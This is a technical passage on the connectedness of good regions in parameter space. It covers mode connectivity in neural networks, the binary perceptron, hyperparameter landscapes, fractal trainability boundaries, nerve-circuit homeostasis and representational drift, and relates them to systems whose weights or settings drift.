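Real networks are much narrower than this. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so the theorem would require 100,000 units in the first hidden layer. Nguyen notes that the result does not directly apply to the image networks in which others had found connecting paths. The condition also gets harder to meet as a system learns from more examples. A network with 1,000 units in its first hidden layer meets it for up to 500 examples. Beyond that, the theorem no longer guarantees that the region is connected,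 though it may still be.

*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes a condition on the trained networks instead of extreme width. The paper defines a solution as ε-dropout stable if half the units in each layer can be removed, and the rest rescaled, without raising the loss by more than ε. (Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off units.) Any two such solutions are connected by a path on which the loss is never more than ε above that of the worse endpoint.

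Their path works like the one in the table. When the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can change without affecting the output, as a₂ did while b₂ was zero. Each network is first changed so that it uses only half of its units. The unused half then takes on the other network's weights, and the output weights shift gradually from one half to the other. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) also derives connectedness from dropout stability in networks with several hidden layers.

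The number of straight segments in this path grows with the number of layers. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce it to ten for networks that meet a stronger condition, noise stability, under which noise in one layer's signals has little effect on later layers. This links connectedness to robustness, although to noise in the signals rather than in the weights.

Trained networks meet these conditions at least roughly. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small image networks with 32 filters per layer were fairly dropout stable on handwritten digits, even when trained without dropout. They also trained two larger networks, both VGG-11, with dropout and constructed a path between them along which the training loss stayed fairly low. On the straight line between the two, the loss rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. VGG-11 networks trained without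 dropout looked similarly stable except in the first few layers.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Kuditipudi and colleagues also prove that for a network with one hidden layer of any width, there is a dataset on which two of the network's perfect solutions are disconnected, even though two hidden units are enough to fit the data. A claim about connectedness must therefore be limited to particular solutions, usually those that training finds.

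### The binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is a simple model in which nearly all solutions can be isolated while an algorithm still finds connected ones. A solution sets each of n weights to 1 or −1 so that m random constraints hold. In the symmetric version, each constraint multiplies the weights by random signs and requires their sum, divided by √n, to lie between −κ and κ. Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in one weight, and a cluster is a set of solutions linked through chains of neighbours.

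A rough calculation shows why most solutions have no neighbours. With 10,000 weights, 10,000 constraints and κ = 1, flipping one weight changes every sum by 0.02. In a typical solution, about 140 of the sums are within 0.02 of a limit, and the flip pushes about half of them over it. The chance that a given flip breaks no constraints is about e⁻⁷⁰, so almost certainly none of the 10,000 possible flips leads to another solution.

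Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, prove that a large connected cluster of solutions exists when there are few enough constraints per weight. In the symmetric version, the cluster contains solutions that differ in all n weights, so flipping one weight at a time can lead from a solution to its opposite without leaving the cluster. The cluster holds only an exponentially small share of all solutions, but an algorithm whose running time grows as n² finds solutions in it with high probability.

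Large clusters also exist when there are more constraints. For κ = 1, solutions exist up to about 1.8 constraints per weight, and at any ratio below that limit there are clusters whose members differ in a fixed fraction of the weights. Abbe and colleagues find these clusters by looking for solutions with room to spare. In the example, if all the sums lie between −0.9 and 0.9, any five weights can flip without breaking a constraint. Many more can usually flip because the changes partly cancel, so a solution with room to spare is connected to many others.

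*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) explains that researchers expect poorly connected solutions to be hard to find or to move between. In one asymmetric version of the binary perceptron, solutions exist up to about 0.83 constraints per weight, but no known efficient algorithm works close to this limit.

A model with random constraints and two-valued weights is very different from a language model, and Abbe and colleagues leave open whether neural networks in general have similar clusters. But the result does show that counting solutions, or picking them at random, can be misleading, because nearly all solutions may be isolated while the ones a learning system reaches are connected.

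### Curved paths between trained networks

In 2018, two groups independently found low-loss paths between networks trained from different random starting points. One group, Draxler and colleagues, adapted a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between two trained networks, then moved each point toward lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so the points didn't slide back to the ends. Where the loss between two neighbouring points was too high, they added another point and repeated the process. Finding one path took about as much computation as training one network.

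The experiments used ten trained networks for each of several designs. For ResNet-20, an image classifier, the average training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.0162 at the trained networks and 0.0324 at the highest points of the paths between them. Test error rose only from 8.5% to 8.9%. Both increases were larger on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, where the training loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and its test error from 30.3% to 32.4%.

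Whether such networks are connected depends on the accuracy required. At 91%, an average path between the ResNet-20 networks stays in the good region, but at 91.3% it does not. Another path might, since the search gives only an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier.

A path from A to B can also be joined to a path from B to C. The combined path connects A to C, and its highest loss is no greater than the higher of the two paths' maximum losses, so nine paths are enough to connect ten networks. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all low-loss parameters form one connected region, but ten networks per design cannot establish that, and the counterexample from Kuditipudi and colleagues shows that it does not hold for every network and dataset.

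Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a simple curve with one adjustable bend is enough. Their algorithm picks a random point on the curve, computes the loss there and moves the bend to reduce it, then repeats this with other points. The table gives the worst test error at the endpoints, on the straight line and on a smooth curve of this kind:

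| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

They also connected two small recurrent networks that predict the next word of a text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly such a model predicts the text, was about 79 for the two networks, 616 at the worst point on the straight line between them and 84 at the worst point on the curve.

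More than one curve can connect the same pair of networks. Two searches between the same two VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart, ended with bends 29.6 apart. In another test, adding units to a network's layers reduced the barrier and made the curve straighter. Draxler and colleagues also found lower barriers in wider and deeper networks. Both results fit the idea that spare parameters create paths between networks.

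### Straight paths and matching units

Networks that share the early part of their training can often be connected by a straight path of low error, without a curve. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes a test in which researchers partly train a network, copy it, and finish training the two copies with different random noise, such as a different order of examples. They then measure the error along the straight line between the two trained networks. For standard image networks, the error stayed low along this line if the copy was made after an early point in training. Models fine-tuned from the same language model share far more of their training, so straight paths between them are more likely than between models trained separately.

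When two networks are trained separately, part of the loss barrier between them comes from the order of their units. In the four-weight model, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are the same network with its two units swapped. Halfway between them, all the weights are ½, the output is ½ and the loss is ¼. If we first swap the units of one network, the two become identical and the barrier disappears.

Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth and colleagues, 2022) reorders the units of one trained network to match those of another. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, report that this method gave straight paths with no barrier between certain modified ResNets. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) goes beyond single paths and describes a search for simplexes (triangles and their counterparts in higher dimensions)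 that join several trained networks through a volume of low loss.

Reordering units does not always remove the barrier between two solutions. For example, the best reordering only reduces the barrier between (−1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) from 1 to ¼. Reversing the signs of both −1 weights removes the barrier and leaves the output unchanged. Transformers allow many changes that preserve the output, including rotations of the signals that pass between layers.

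Theus and colleagues therefore combined reordering with rotations. In their best method, they learn the alignment by gradient descent, choosing the one that gives the lowest loss near the middle of the line. They trained small vision transformers, which classify images, and two six-layer language models of the GPT-2 type, each pair from separate starting points. These were the barriers on test data:

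| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Match internal signals | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Match weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The remaining barrier of 0.41 for language is not negligible. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the right next word piece is about a third lower at the worst point than expected from the endpoints. Without alignment, it is about 77 times lower.

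These straight paths lead to a rewritten copy of the second model, not to its original weights. The copy is just as good if only the second model's behaviour matters. But the alignment requires an already trained second model, and a drifting system usually has no such target.

The original weights may be reachable as well. A rotation can be applied gradually without changing behaviour, but a swap of two units generally cannot. Spare units solve this problem too. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that if half the units in every hidden layer are unused, a path of five straight segments can put the others in any order while keeping the loss constant.

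Research from 2026 broadly supports this picture. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight paths between the raw weights of two models typically fail, but often work once the models' symmetries are taken into account. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies the symmetries of the attention mechanism in transformers for the same purpose. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search for curved paths to models that generate data or learn by comparing examples, without shared training or reordering of units. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), a search found a path between separately trained models that add numbers modulo 97, and the training loss stayed below 0.0015 along the whole path.

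The language models in these experiments were small, and training a large model from several independent starting points is expensive. It remains uncertain whether separately trained models with billions of weights are connected.

### Different mechanisms at equal loss

A connected region may contain models that reach the same score in different ways. Garipov and colleagues took a curve connecting two independently trained models and combined the predictions of the model at one end with those of a second model at different points along the curve. Once the second model was about 40% of the way along, the combination made as few errors as a combination of the two endpoints, so the models on the curve did not all compute the same function.

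Models in the same connected good region can perform differently when the data change. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in all the training data. Every point with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero training loss, so the good region is a straight line. The model uses only x₁ at (1, 0) and only x₂ at (0, 1). It could drift along the line from the first point to the second with zero training loss throughout, then fail once x₂ stopped matching x₁.

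Lubana and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. Some of their networks relied on the object in a picture, and others on a misleading cue that accompanied it in training. They argue that two networks with no straight low-loss path between them rely on different mechanisms, even if a curved path joins them. But as the example above shows, a straight path with no barrier can also join networks that rely on different mechanisms. A system that relies on connectedness would therefore need tests in which the possible cues point to different answers.

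### Paths that learning does not take

Nguyen stresses that connectedness does not guarantee that local search will find the best parameters, as do Kuditipudi and colleagues. For example, suppose the four-weight model is at (1, 1, 0, 0) when the right output changes from 1 to −1. Its low-loss regions are connected at every threshold, but the slope is zero for both spare weights, so gradient descent leaves them at zero. With a small learning rate, gradient descent lowers a₁ and b₁ equally until all four weights are close to zero, where the slopes vanish and the loss is still 1. A little noise would push the model off this point.

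However, noise does not always move a network along the path with the lowest barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that get stuck in a poor solution and later leave it because of randomness in training. On the lowest path out of one such state, the loss rises by only about 0.003, but the time the networks took to escape implies a far larger barrier. This may be because, in a space of many dimensions, the lowest crossing is so narrow that random movement rarely hits it.

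In these experiments, the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size (the number of examples used per step) divided by the learning rate. If the barrier makes escape e⁵, or about 150, times slower at one learning rate, then at half that rate escape is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times slower. A lower learning rate therefore makes a system less likely to leave a good region by accident, but the system may also take much longer to cross into a better one.

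The good region around a path can also be too thin for drifting weights to stay inside it. Abbe and colleagues picture the large cluster in the binary perceptron as a very wide but thin web. In the four-weight model, if outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 count as good, the weights on the circular path from the first example can move about 0.07 in the worst direction before leaving the region. A different path with zero loss could pass through (10, 0.1, 0, 0), where they can move only 0.01. If each weight has a typical random error of 0.02, the output error on the circular path is typically about 0.03, well within the allowed 0.1. At (10, 0.1, 0, 0) it is typically about 0.2, so the model fails there more than half the time.

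Both paths have a loss barrier of zero, because the barrier measures only the loss exactly on the path. A better test for a drifting system would add noise to the weights at many points along the path and record the worst score.

### Functionally invariant paths

The search methods of Draxler and Garipov and their colleagues need two finished models. In *Engineering Flexible Machine Learning Systems by Traversing Functionally Invariant Paths* (2024), Raghavan and colleagues start from one trained network and look for a route towards a second goal, such as learning a new task or setting many weights to zero. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

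1. Measure how the network's outputs on its old data would change if each weight moved slightly.
2. Choose a direction that changes those outputs as little as possible while making progress towards the second goal.
3. Take a small step in that direction.

In a simplified version for the four-weight model, the network starts at (1, 1, 0, 0), and the second goal is to reach (0, 0, 1, 1). The direct route would immediately lower a₁ and b₁ and reduce the output. At the start, the output is sensitive to a₁ and b₁ but not to a₂ or b₂, so removing the part of the move that would change the output leaves the direction (0, 0, 1, 1). Raising a₂ and b₂ by 0.1 each leads to (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1), where the output is 1.01. Once the second pair contributes to the output, the next step lowers the first pair slightly. Further steps follow the circular path without using its formula.

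Small errors add up because each step is straight while the path curves. With steps of 0.1 per weight, the model needs about 16 steps, and its output rises to about 1.16, which is outside the good range. With steps of 0.01, it needs about 160, but its output rises to only about 1.016. Smaller steps therefore keep the behaviour steadier, and a system could also correct the output from time to time.

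Raghavan and colleagues applied the method to image networks and to BERT, an early transformer language model. They report that it matched or beat leading methods at learning tasks in sequence, removing weights and resisting deliberately altered inputs. The method is more useful to a changing system than a path between two finished models, because it does not require a known end point. However, it preserves behaviour only on the data used to measure that behaviour. In the example with two matching inputs, it would treat a move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as harmless.

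## Systems with few parameters: control settings and nerve circuits

Researchers can map the whole parameter space of a system that has only a few parameters. Trying five values for each of four control settings means testing 625 combinations. For a model with seven billion weights, the number of combinations would be almost five billion digits long. Researchers can therefore map entire regions of good behaviour for the control settings of learning algorithms and for small nerve circuits, whereas tests on language models cover only the area around a trained model or the paths between a few trained models.

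### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, and makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering them. Its main control settings are the population size, the number of generations, the crossover rate (how often it combines two candidates), the mutation rate and the tournament size (how many candidates compete in each selection).

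Sipper, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Correction to: Investigating the parameter space of evolutionary algorithms*, revisited a large search for usable settings that they had published the year before. In that search, they drew all five settings at random and ran the algorithm once on each problem in a group. A combination counted as usable only if it reached the required accuracy on every problem. They used two software packages, DEAP and M4GP, and 25 problems in all:

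| Software and problems | Accuracy required | Usable combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP, 5 problems | 0.97 (0.93 for spam detection) | 110 of 2,693 | 4.1% |
| M4GP, 10 easier problems | 0.97 | 207 of 2,610 | 7.9% |
| M4GP, 10 harder problems | 0.88 | 48 of 5,432 | 0.9% |

Usable values covered nearly the full range of every setting. The main restrictions were that crossover and mutation rates could not both be low, and that population size and the number of generations could not both be very low.

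Shares this small can still leave a lot of room in each setting. A box that fills 4.1% of a five-dimensional space can span 0.041^(1/5), or about 53%, of the range of every setting, and one that fills 0.9% can span 39%.

However, the usable combinations need not form a box, and luck may explain some of their scatter. A combination with a 60% chance of solving each of five problems passes all five about 8% of the time, so some of the "usable" combinations may be no better than neighbours that failed. Running each combination several times would show whether this is the case.

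Sipper and colleagues also checked whether the problems were easy enough to solve without evolution. They generated about 250 million random solutions, and none met the criterion. In the DEAP version of this check, they had accidentally limited the random solutions to very small programs. They reran it with much larger ones, and again none passed.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its behaviour affects which data it learns from next, so its best settings may change during training even if the task stays the same.

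Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, tested this with three popular algorithms, DQN, SAC and PPO, each on a different simulated task. They divided training into three or four phases. In each phase, they tried 128 combinations of three settings, with five runs per combination, and started every run from the best agent of the previous phase.

PPO had one high-scoring region, which moved between phases. With SAC, the good values of the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count) stayed in the same narrow range, but the range of good learning rates grew. Each algorithm was tested on a different task, so we can't tell whether the algorithm or the task caused the difference. Even when the peak moves, a fixed setting could still work if the regions above the required score overlap across phases.

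The results were also noisy. In the last phase of PPO, scores for 80% of the combinations clustered around more than one value. An agent that judged a new setting by a single run could easily mistake a lucky run for a good setting.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a flat score over a wide range of values is the usual sign that an algorithm is insensitive to a setting. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured how wide the range of good settings is for four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data. They tried 64 combinations of two settings, the learning rate and the "temperature", which controls how strongly the agent favours actions that seem better than usual. They counted the combinations that reached at least 90% of the algorithm's best success rate. The tasks included AntMaze-M, in which a simulated four-legged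 robot walks through a maze, and Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block.

| Algorithm | AntMaze-M, best success | AntMaze-M, share near best | Cube, best success | Cube, share near best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 0.83 | 66% | 0.28 | 8% |
| QRL | 0.84 | 59% | 0.18 | 2% |
| GCIQL | 0.70 | 3% | 0.77 | 28% |
| GCIVL | 0.74 | 3% | 0.91 | 56% |

The same algorithm can thus have a wide good region on one task and a very narrow one on another. The size of the region also depends on whether the threshold is relative or absolute. On a third task, a quarter of the CRL combinations came within 80% of the best success rate, but that rate was only 0.19. With an absolute threshold of b = 0.5, the region would be empty.

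Width within one task is not enough for a system whose tasks change. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the average score with settings tuned separately for each task, minus the average score with the best single combination for all tasks:

Φ = mean over tasks of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [mean over tasks of Γ(e, h)]

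where Γ(e, h) is the normalised score of settings h on task e. Suppose there are two combinations and two tasks. The first combination scores 1.0 and 0.4 on the tasks, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.9. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.95, either combination alone averages 0.70, and Φ is 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues compared versions of PPO on five simulated walking and swimming bodies, with 625 combinations of four settings and 200 runs of each. No version both improved the score after tuning and reduced sensitivity to the settings. Normalising the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual choice) raised the score after tuning but made PPO more dependent on tuning for each body.

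Adkins and colleagues' measure may make the settings look safer than they are for a drifting system. They left out combinations that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged only the non-diverging runs for the rest. A self-tuning agent could not discard its failures. Most settings were also tested at values a factor of ten apart, so the experiment gives little evidence about how small errors affect the score.

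They also counted how many settings an engineer must tune for each task to get 95% of the fully tuned score. For some versions, tuning three of the four settings gave nearly all the benefit, while for others the score kept rising with every extra setting tuned. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found that most of the algorithms they tested depended mainly on one to three settings, but which settings mattered often changed with the dataset. For ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but sequence length mattered more on several datasets. A system that tunes only the few settings that currently matter may therefore miss one that becomes important later.

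Omi and colleagues ranked settings by how steadily the score rose or fell with each one. This method can miss a setting whose best value is in the middle of its range, because the score's rise on one side cancels its fall on the other.

Their results suggest that the best settings form a plateau. Across all settings, scores varied more between settings than between repeated runs of the same setting in 92% of cases. Among the best quarter of settings, changing the settings made little more difference than rerunning the same ones. This is partly because selecting the settings with the highest scores narrows the spread. The runs also used fixed datasets, which avoided the feedback between behaviour and data that makes ordinary reinforcement learning unstable.

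A new task can require settings outside the plateau. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an example from robotics, in which a PPO agent learns to park a car. The settings that worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking failed for parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger batches of experience and longer training. The paper concludes that designers must either find settings that suit all future tasks or let the agent tune itself while it runs.

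### The boundary between training and divergence

The edge of a good region may be much more complicated than a smooth curve. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, repeatedly trained a network with 16 hidden units, changing only two settings, usually the learning rates of its two layers. Each pair of settings became one pixel in a picture, coloured by whether training converged or diverged. Zooming in on the boundary kept revealing finer detail, over more than ten orders of magnitude. This happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches of data and one with a single training example.

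According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the boundaries had fractal dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve so crinkled that it fills an area has dimension 2. This number affects how precisely a system must hold its settings. If a boundary has dimension D, the share of settings that lie within a distance ε of it shrinks roughly as

ε^(2 − D)

Halving the share of settings at risk therefore requires errors 2^(1/(2 − D)) times smaller. For a smooth boundary, halving the errors is enough. With D = 1.55, they must be about 4.7 times smaller, and with D = 1.98, about 10¹⁵ times smaller.

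A system can avoid the problem by staying well inside the region, where small errors do no harm. But Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings are usually close to the edge of instability, so a tuner that optimizes only the score tends to move toward that edge. A safer tuner would score each setting by its worst result under small errors.

Sohl-Dickstein chose where to zoom by hand and notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, when the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer learns, which reduces training to ordinary linear regression. The test for success was also lenient. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, a run passed if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting loss. The boundary could look different under a stricter test.

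Later papers suggest that the effect extends beyond this small network. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like boundaries for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models. The title of *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) indicates that a much simpler cause may be enough to produce such boundaries.

### How weights and learning rates interact

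The range of good learning rates depends on the current weights. Near a minimum with sharpness λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies an error across the strip by 1 − ηλ, so it is stable only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ. In the two-weight model, this limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). At η = 0.1, such an error shrinks by 40% per step at the first point but grows 19-fold per step at the second.

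Harmless drift in the weights can thus make a good learning rate bad. For η = 0.1, the strip becomes unstable at about (3.15, 0.32), where the sharpness reaches 20. The system can continue along the strip if it lowers its learning rate before its weights pass this point, but it leaves the good region if the weights pass it first. Whether the good region is connected therefore depends on all the parameters together, and a path for the weights may exist only at some learning rates.

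Gradient descent can also move the weights out of sharp places by itself. If e is the error w₁w₂ − 1, one step on the two-weight model changes the imbalance between its weights exactly as follows:

(w₁² − w₂²)_new = (1 − 4η²e²)(w₁² − w₂²)

When the model swings from one side of the strip to the other, e is not zero, so moderate swings make the weights more equal. Sharpness is lower at points on the strip where the weights are more equal.

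For example, suppose η = 0.1 and training starts at (4, 0.26), where the sharpness is too high. The loss climbs from 0.0016 to about 33 in seven steps, at which point the model is unusable, then falls to 0.02 on the next step. The model settles near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is only about 4.8. If training starts at (10, 0.11) with the same learning rate, the weights grow without limit.

In real networks, the process is usually milder. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks on all the data at every step. Sharpness tended to rise until it reached about 2/η, then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell in the long run.

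In *Self-Stabilization* (2022), Damian, Nichani and Lee explained why sharpness hovers around 2/η. Once it exceeds 2/η, the weights begin to swing along the sharpest direction. As the swings grow, the variation in curvature pushes the weights towards flatter areas, until the swings die down. Cohen, Damian and colleagues later averaged out the swings in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* to predict the smoother path that the weights follow on average. These results apply most directly to training on all the data at once. With small random batches, sharpness often stays below 2/η.

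When a system that tunes its own learning rate lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01, each step becomes smaller, but sharpness can also rise from about 20 to as much as 200. If the system later returns to 0.1 to learn something new, that rate may be unstable at its current weights. It would have to raise the rate gradually, so that the weights have time to move to flatter areas.

### The stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters

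Nerve circuits adjust themselves too. A neuron can live for many years, but it replaces its ion channels, the proteins that let electric current through its membrane, within hours to weeks. To keep working, it has to hold its electrical behaviour steady while it replaces them.

Much of the evidence comes from a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters, in which three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit. They picked each of three model neurons from five or six candidates and gave each of seven synapses (connections between neurons) one of five or six strengths. About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order, and about 2% also matched the timing of the rhythm in living animals. Circuits with almost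 identical rhythms often had very different synapses and neurons.

The 2% figure applies only to circuits built from candidate neurons that already had suitable properties, not to all possible circuits. The differences among the working circuits are a more reliable result.

A region with such varied members may not contain their average. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues showed this in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002). They randomly varied the strengths of five currents in a model neuron and collected the versions that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron with the average strengths of this group fired three spikes per burst. The group occupied a curved region and its average lay outside, just as the midpoint between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lies outside the good region in the two-weight model. An engineer who averages the settings of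 several well-tuned systems could likewise end up with a poorly tuned one.

Prinz and colleagues found working circuits at points on a grid, which did not show whether continuous paths joined them. In *Training Deep Neural Density Estimators to Identify Mechanistic Models of Neural Dynamics* (2020), Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues used a version of the circuit with 31 parameters and trained a neural network to estimate which parameter values would reproduce a recorded rhythm. They then took two very different solutions and found a path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. Moving a short way off the path in certain directions destroyed the rhythm. This part of the good region is therefore long and connected but thin, like the strip in the two-weight model, although a path between two solutions does not prove that all solutions are connected.

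The shape of the region also depends on how many properties a neuron has to regulate. Yang, Shakil and colleagues found in *Minimal requirements for a neuron to coregulate many properties and the implications for ion channel correlations and robustness* (2022) that many combinations of channels gave the right value for one property, but few gave the right values for several at once. A neuron could regulate its properties together only if it had more adjustable channels than properties. Even then, regulation failed if the good regions for the separate properties did not overlap. The same limit applies to a language model's overlapping abilities, although the model has far more parameters to adjust.

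### Self-tuning neurons

A neuron cannot measure the rhythm of the whole circuit, so it needs a local signal. In the model that O'Leary, Williams and colleagues published in 2014, in *Cell Types, Network Homeostasis, and Pathological Compensation from a Biologically Plausible Ion Channel Expression Model*, that signal is calcium, which enters the cell when it is active. In simplified form, each channel strength gᵢ changes at the rate

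dgᵢ/dt = (C* − C)/τᵢ

where C is the calcium level, C* is its target and τᵢ sets how quickly that channel type responds. If calcium is too low, the neuron makes more of every channel. The ratios between the response times determine the direction in which the channel strengths move together, so the rule searches along a line instead of the whole space.

This simple rule could build a working rhythm circuit from neurons that each regulated only themselves. When O'Leary and colleagues deleted one type of channel, some of their model neurons fully recovered normal activity, but in others the rule itself caused a loss of function.

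An example with two channels shows how one rule can produce both outcomes. Suppose calcium equals g₁ + g₂, its target is 2, and both channels start at zero and respond equally fast. The neuron settles at (1, 1). If it then loses the second channel, the rule raises g₁ from 1 to 2, which restores the calcium level. The neuron has recovered if its behaviour depends only on the sum of the channels. If its behaviour depends on the balance between them, the rule has made it worse by increasing their difference from 1 to 2.

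A self-tuning AI system that regulates a proxy, such as its users' ratings, faces the same risk, and a faster or more precise tuner would only reach the bad state sooner. A second signal helps only if it detects damage that the first misses.

### Representational drift

Neuroscientists have observed representational drift in larger brain areas. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues reported a clear case in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017). They recorded the same neurons over several weeks as trained mice ran through a virtual maze. Many neurons stopped responding to one part of the task or began responding to another, although the mice kept performing well.

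One possible explanation is that the activity drifts only in directions that don't affect the rest of the brain. Rule, Loback and colleagues tested this on such recordings in *Stable Task Information from an Unstable Neural Population* (2020). They found that the drift was more restricted than chance would predict, which made it easier to read the animal's position and movement from the activity, but part of the drift still steadily degraded any fixed method of reading them. Small, continual changes to the method were enough to compensate, and a simple learning rule could make them.

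Stable behaviour in a drifting system may therefore depend on correction as well as on a wide good region. In the two-weight model, doubling w₁ is harmless only if w₂ halves at the same time. Freezing one part of a system while the parts that supply its inputs keep learning removes this kind of correction.

Artificial networks can drift in a similar way after they have learned a task. In *Representational Drift as a Result of Implicit Regularization* (2024), Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak trained a network on a simple navigation task and kept training it after its performance levelled off. Over a much longer period, fewer of its units became active at any one time. They link this to noisy training, which tends to move a network slowly through the set of good solutions towards flatter parts. On this account, drift can make a system more robust over time. They also found that activity in the hippocampus,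 a brain area involved in navigation, became sparser in four sets of recordings from animals.

The comparison with weight drift is indirect because most recordings measure neural activity, not synaptic strengths. Activity can also change because an animal is more tired or less attentive, even if its synapses stay the same.

### From small systems to large ones

The fraction of parameter settings that work in a small system does not carry over to a large one. If a system works when every parameter lies within the middle 53% of its range, a random choice succeeds about 4% of the time with five parameters and about three times in 10²⁸ with 100. Each parameter tolerates the same error in both systems, but random search is practical only with five parameters. In a large system, the search must therefore start near a good point and follow the good region from there, as gradient descent does.

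Large models still have few control settings compared with their weights, so engineers can study those settings in much the same way. The main obstacle is the computing power needed for each trial. Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement on tasks with continuous movements came within 25 to 50 trials. This is consistent with a fairly wide region of good settings, since 25 random trials have a 93% chance of including at least one of the best 10% of settings. But 25 full training runs of a large language model would be extremely expensive, and the best settings may have changed before the runs finish.

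Evolution has probably favoured nerve circuits with wide regions of good behaviour, because animals whose rhythms failed whenever their ion channels varied slightly would have been less likely to survive. Ordinary training of artificial networks favours a low loss at the current weights, and any tolerance to changes in those weights is mostly a by-product. Designers can train for some tolerance by adding noise to the weights, but only to the kinds of change they think to include.

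## How the good region moves when knowledge changes

A system that used to work can fail because its parameters drifted out of a fixed good region, or because the region moved while the parameters stayed the same. Users see the same failure in both cases, but each needs a different repair.

### A retrieval threshold that stops working

Suppose an agent searches its memory by scoring how similar each entry is to the current question and returning every entry that scores above a threshold τ, which is a control setting. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 for irrelevant entries, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05 for relevant ones. The search counts as good if it finds at least 90% of the relevant entries and returns no more than two irrelevant ones on average.

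To find 90% of the relevant entries, τ must be below 0.436, whatever the size of the memory. The limit on irrelevant results depends on their number N:

N × (1 − Φ(τ/0.1)) ≤ 2

| Entries in memory | Good range of τ | Irrelevant results at τ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.288 to 0.436 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.354 to 0.436 | 13.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.411 to 0.436 | 135 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 1,350 |

A τ of 0.30 works well when the memory holds 1,000 entries. If the memory grows to 100,000 entries, the same setting returns 135 irrelevant entries and the search fails, because the good region has moved and no longer includes 0.30. If the memory instead stays at 1,000 entries and a self-tuning agent lowers τ to 0.27, the search returns about 3.5 irrelevant entries and also fails, this time because τ has moved out of the good region.

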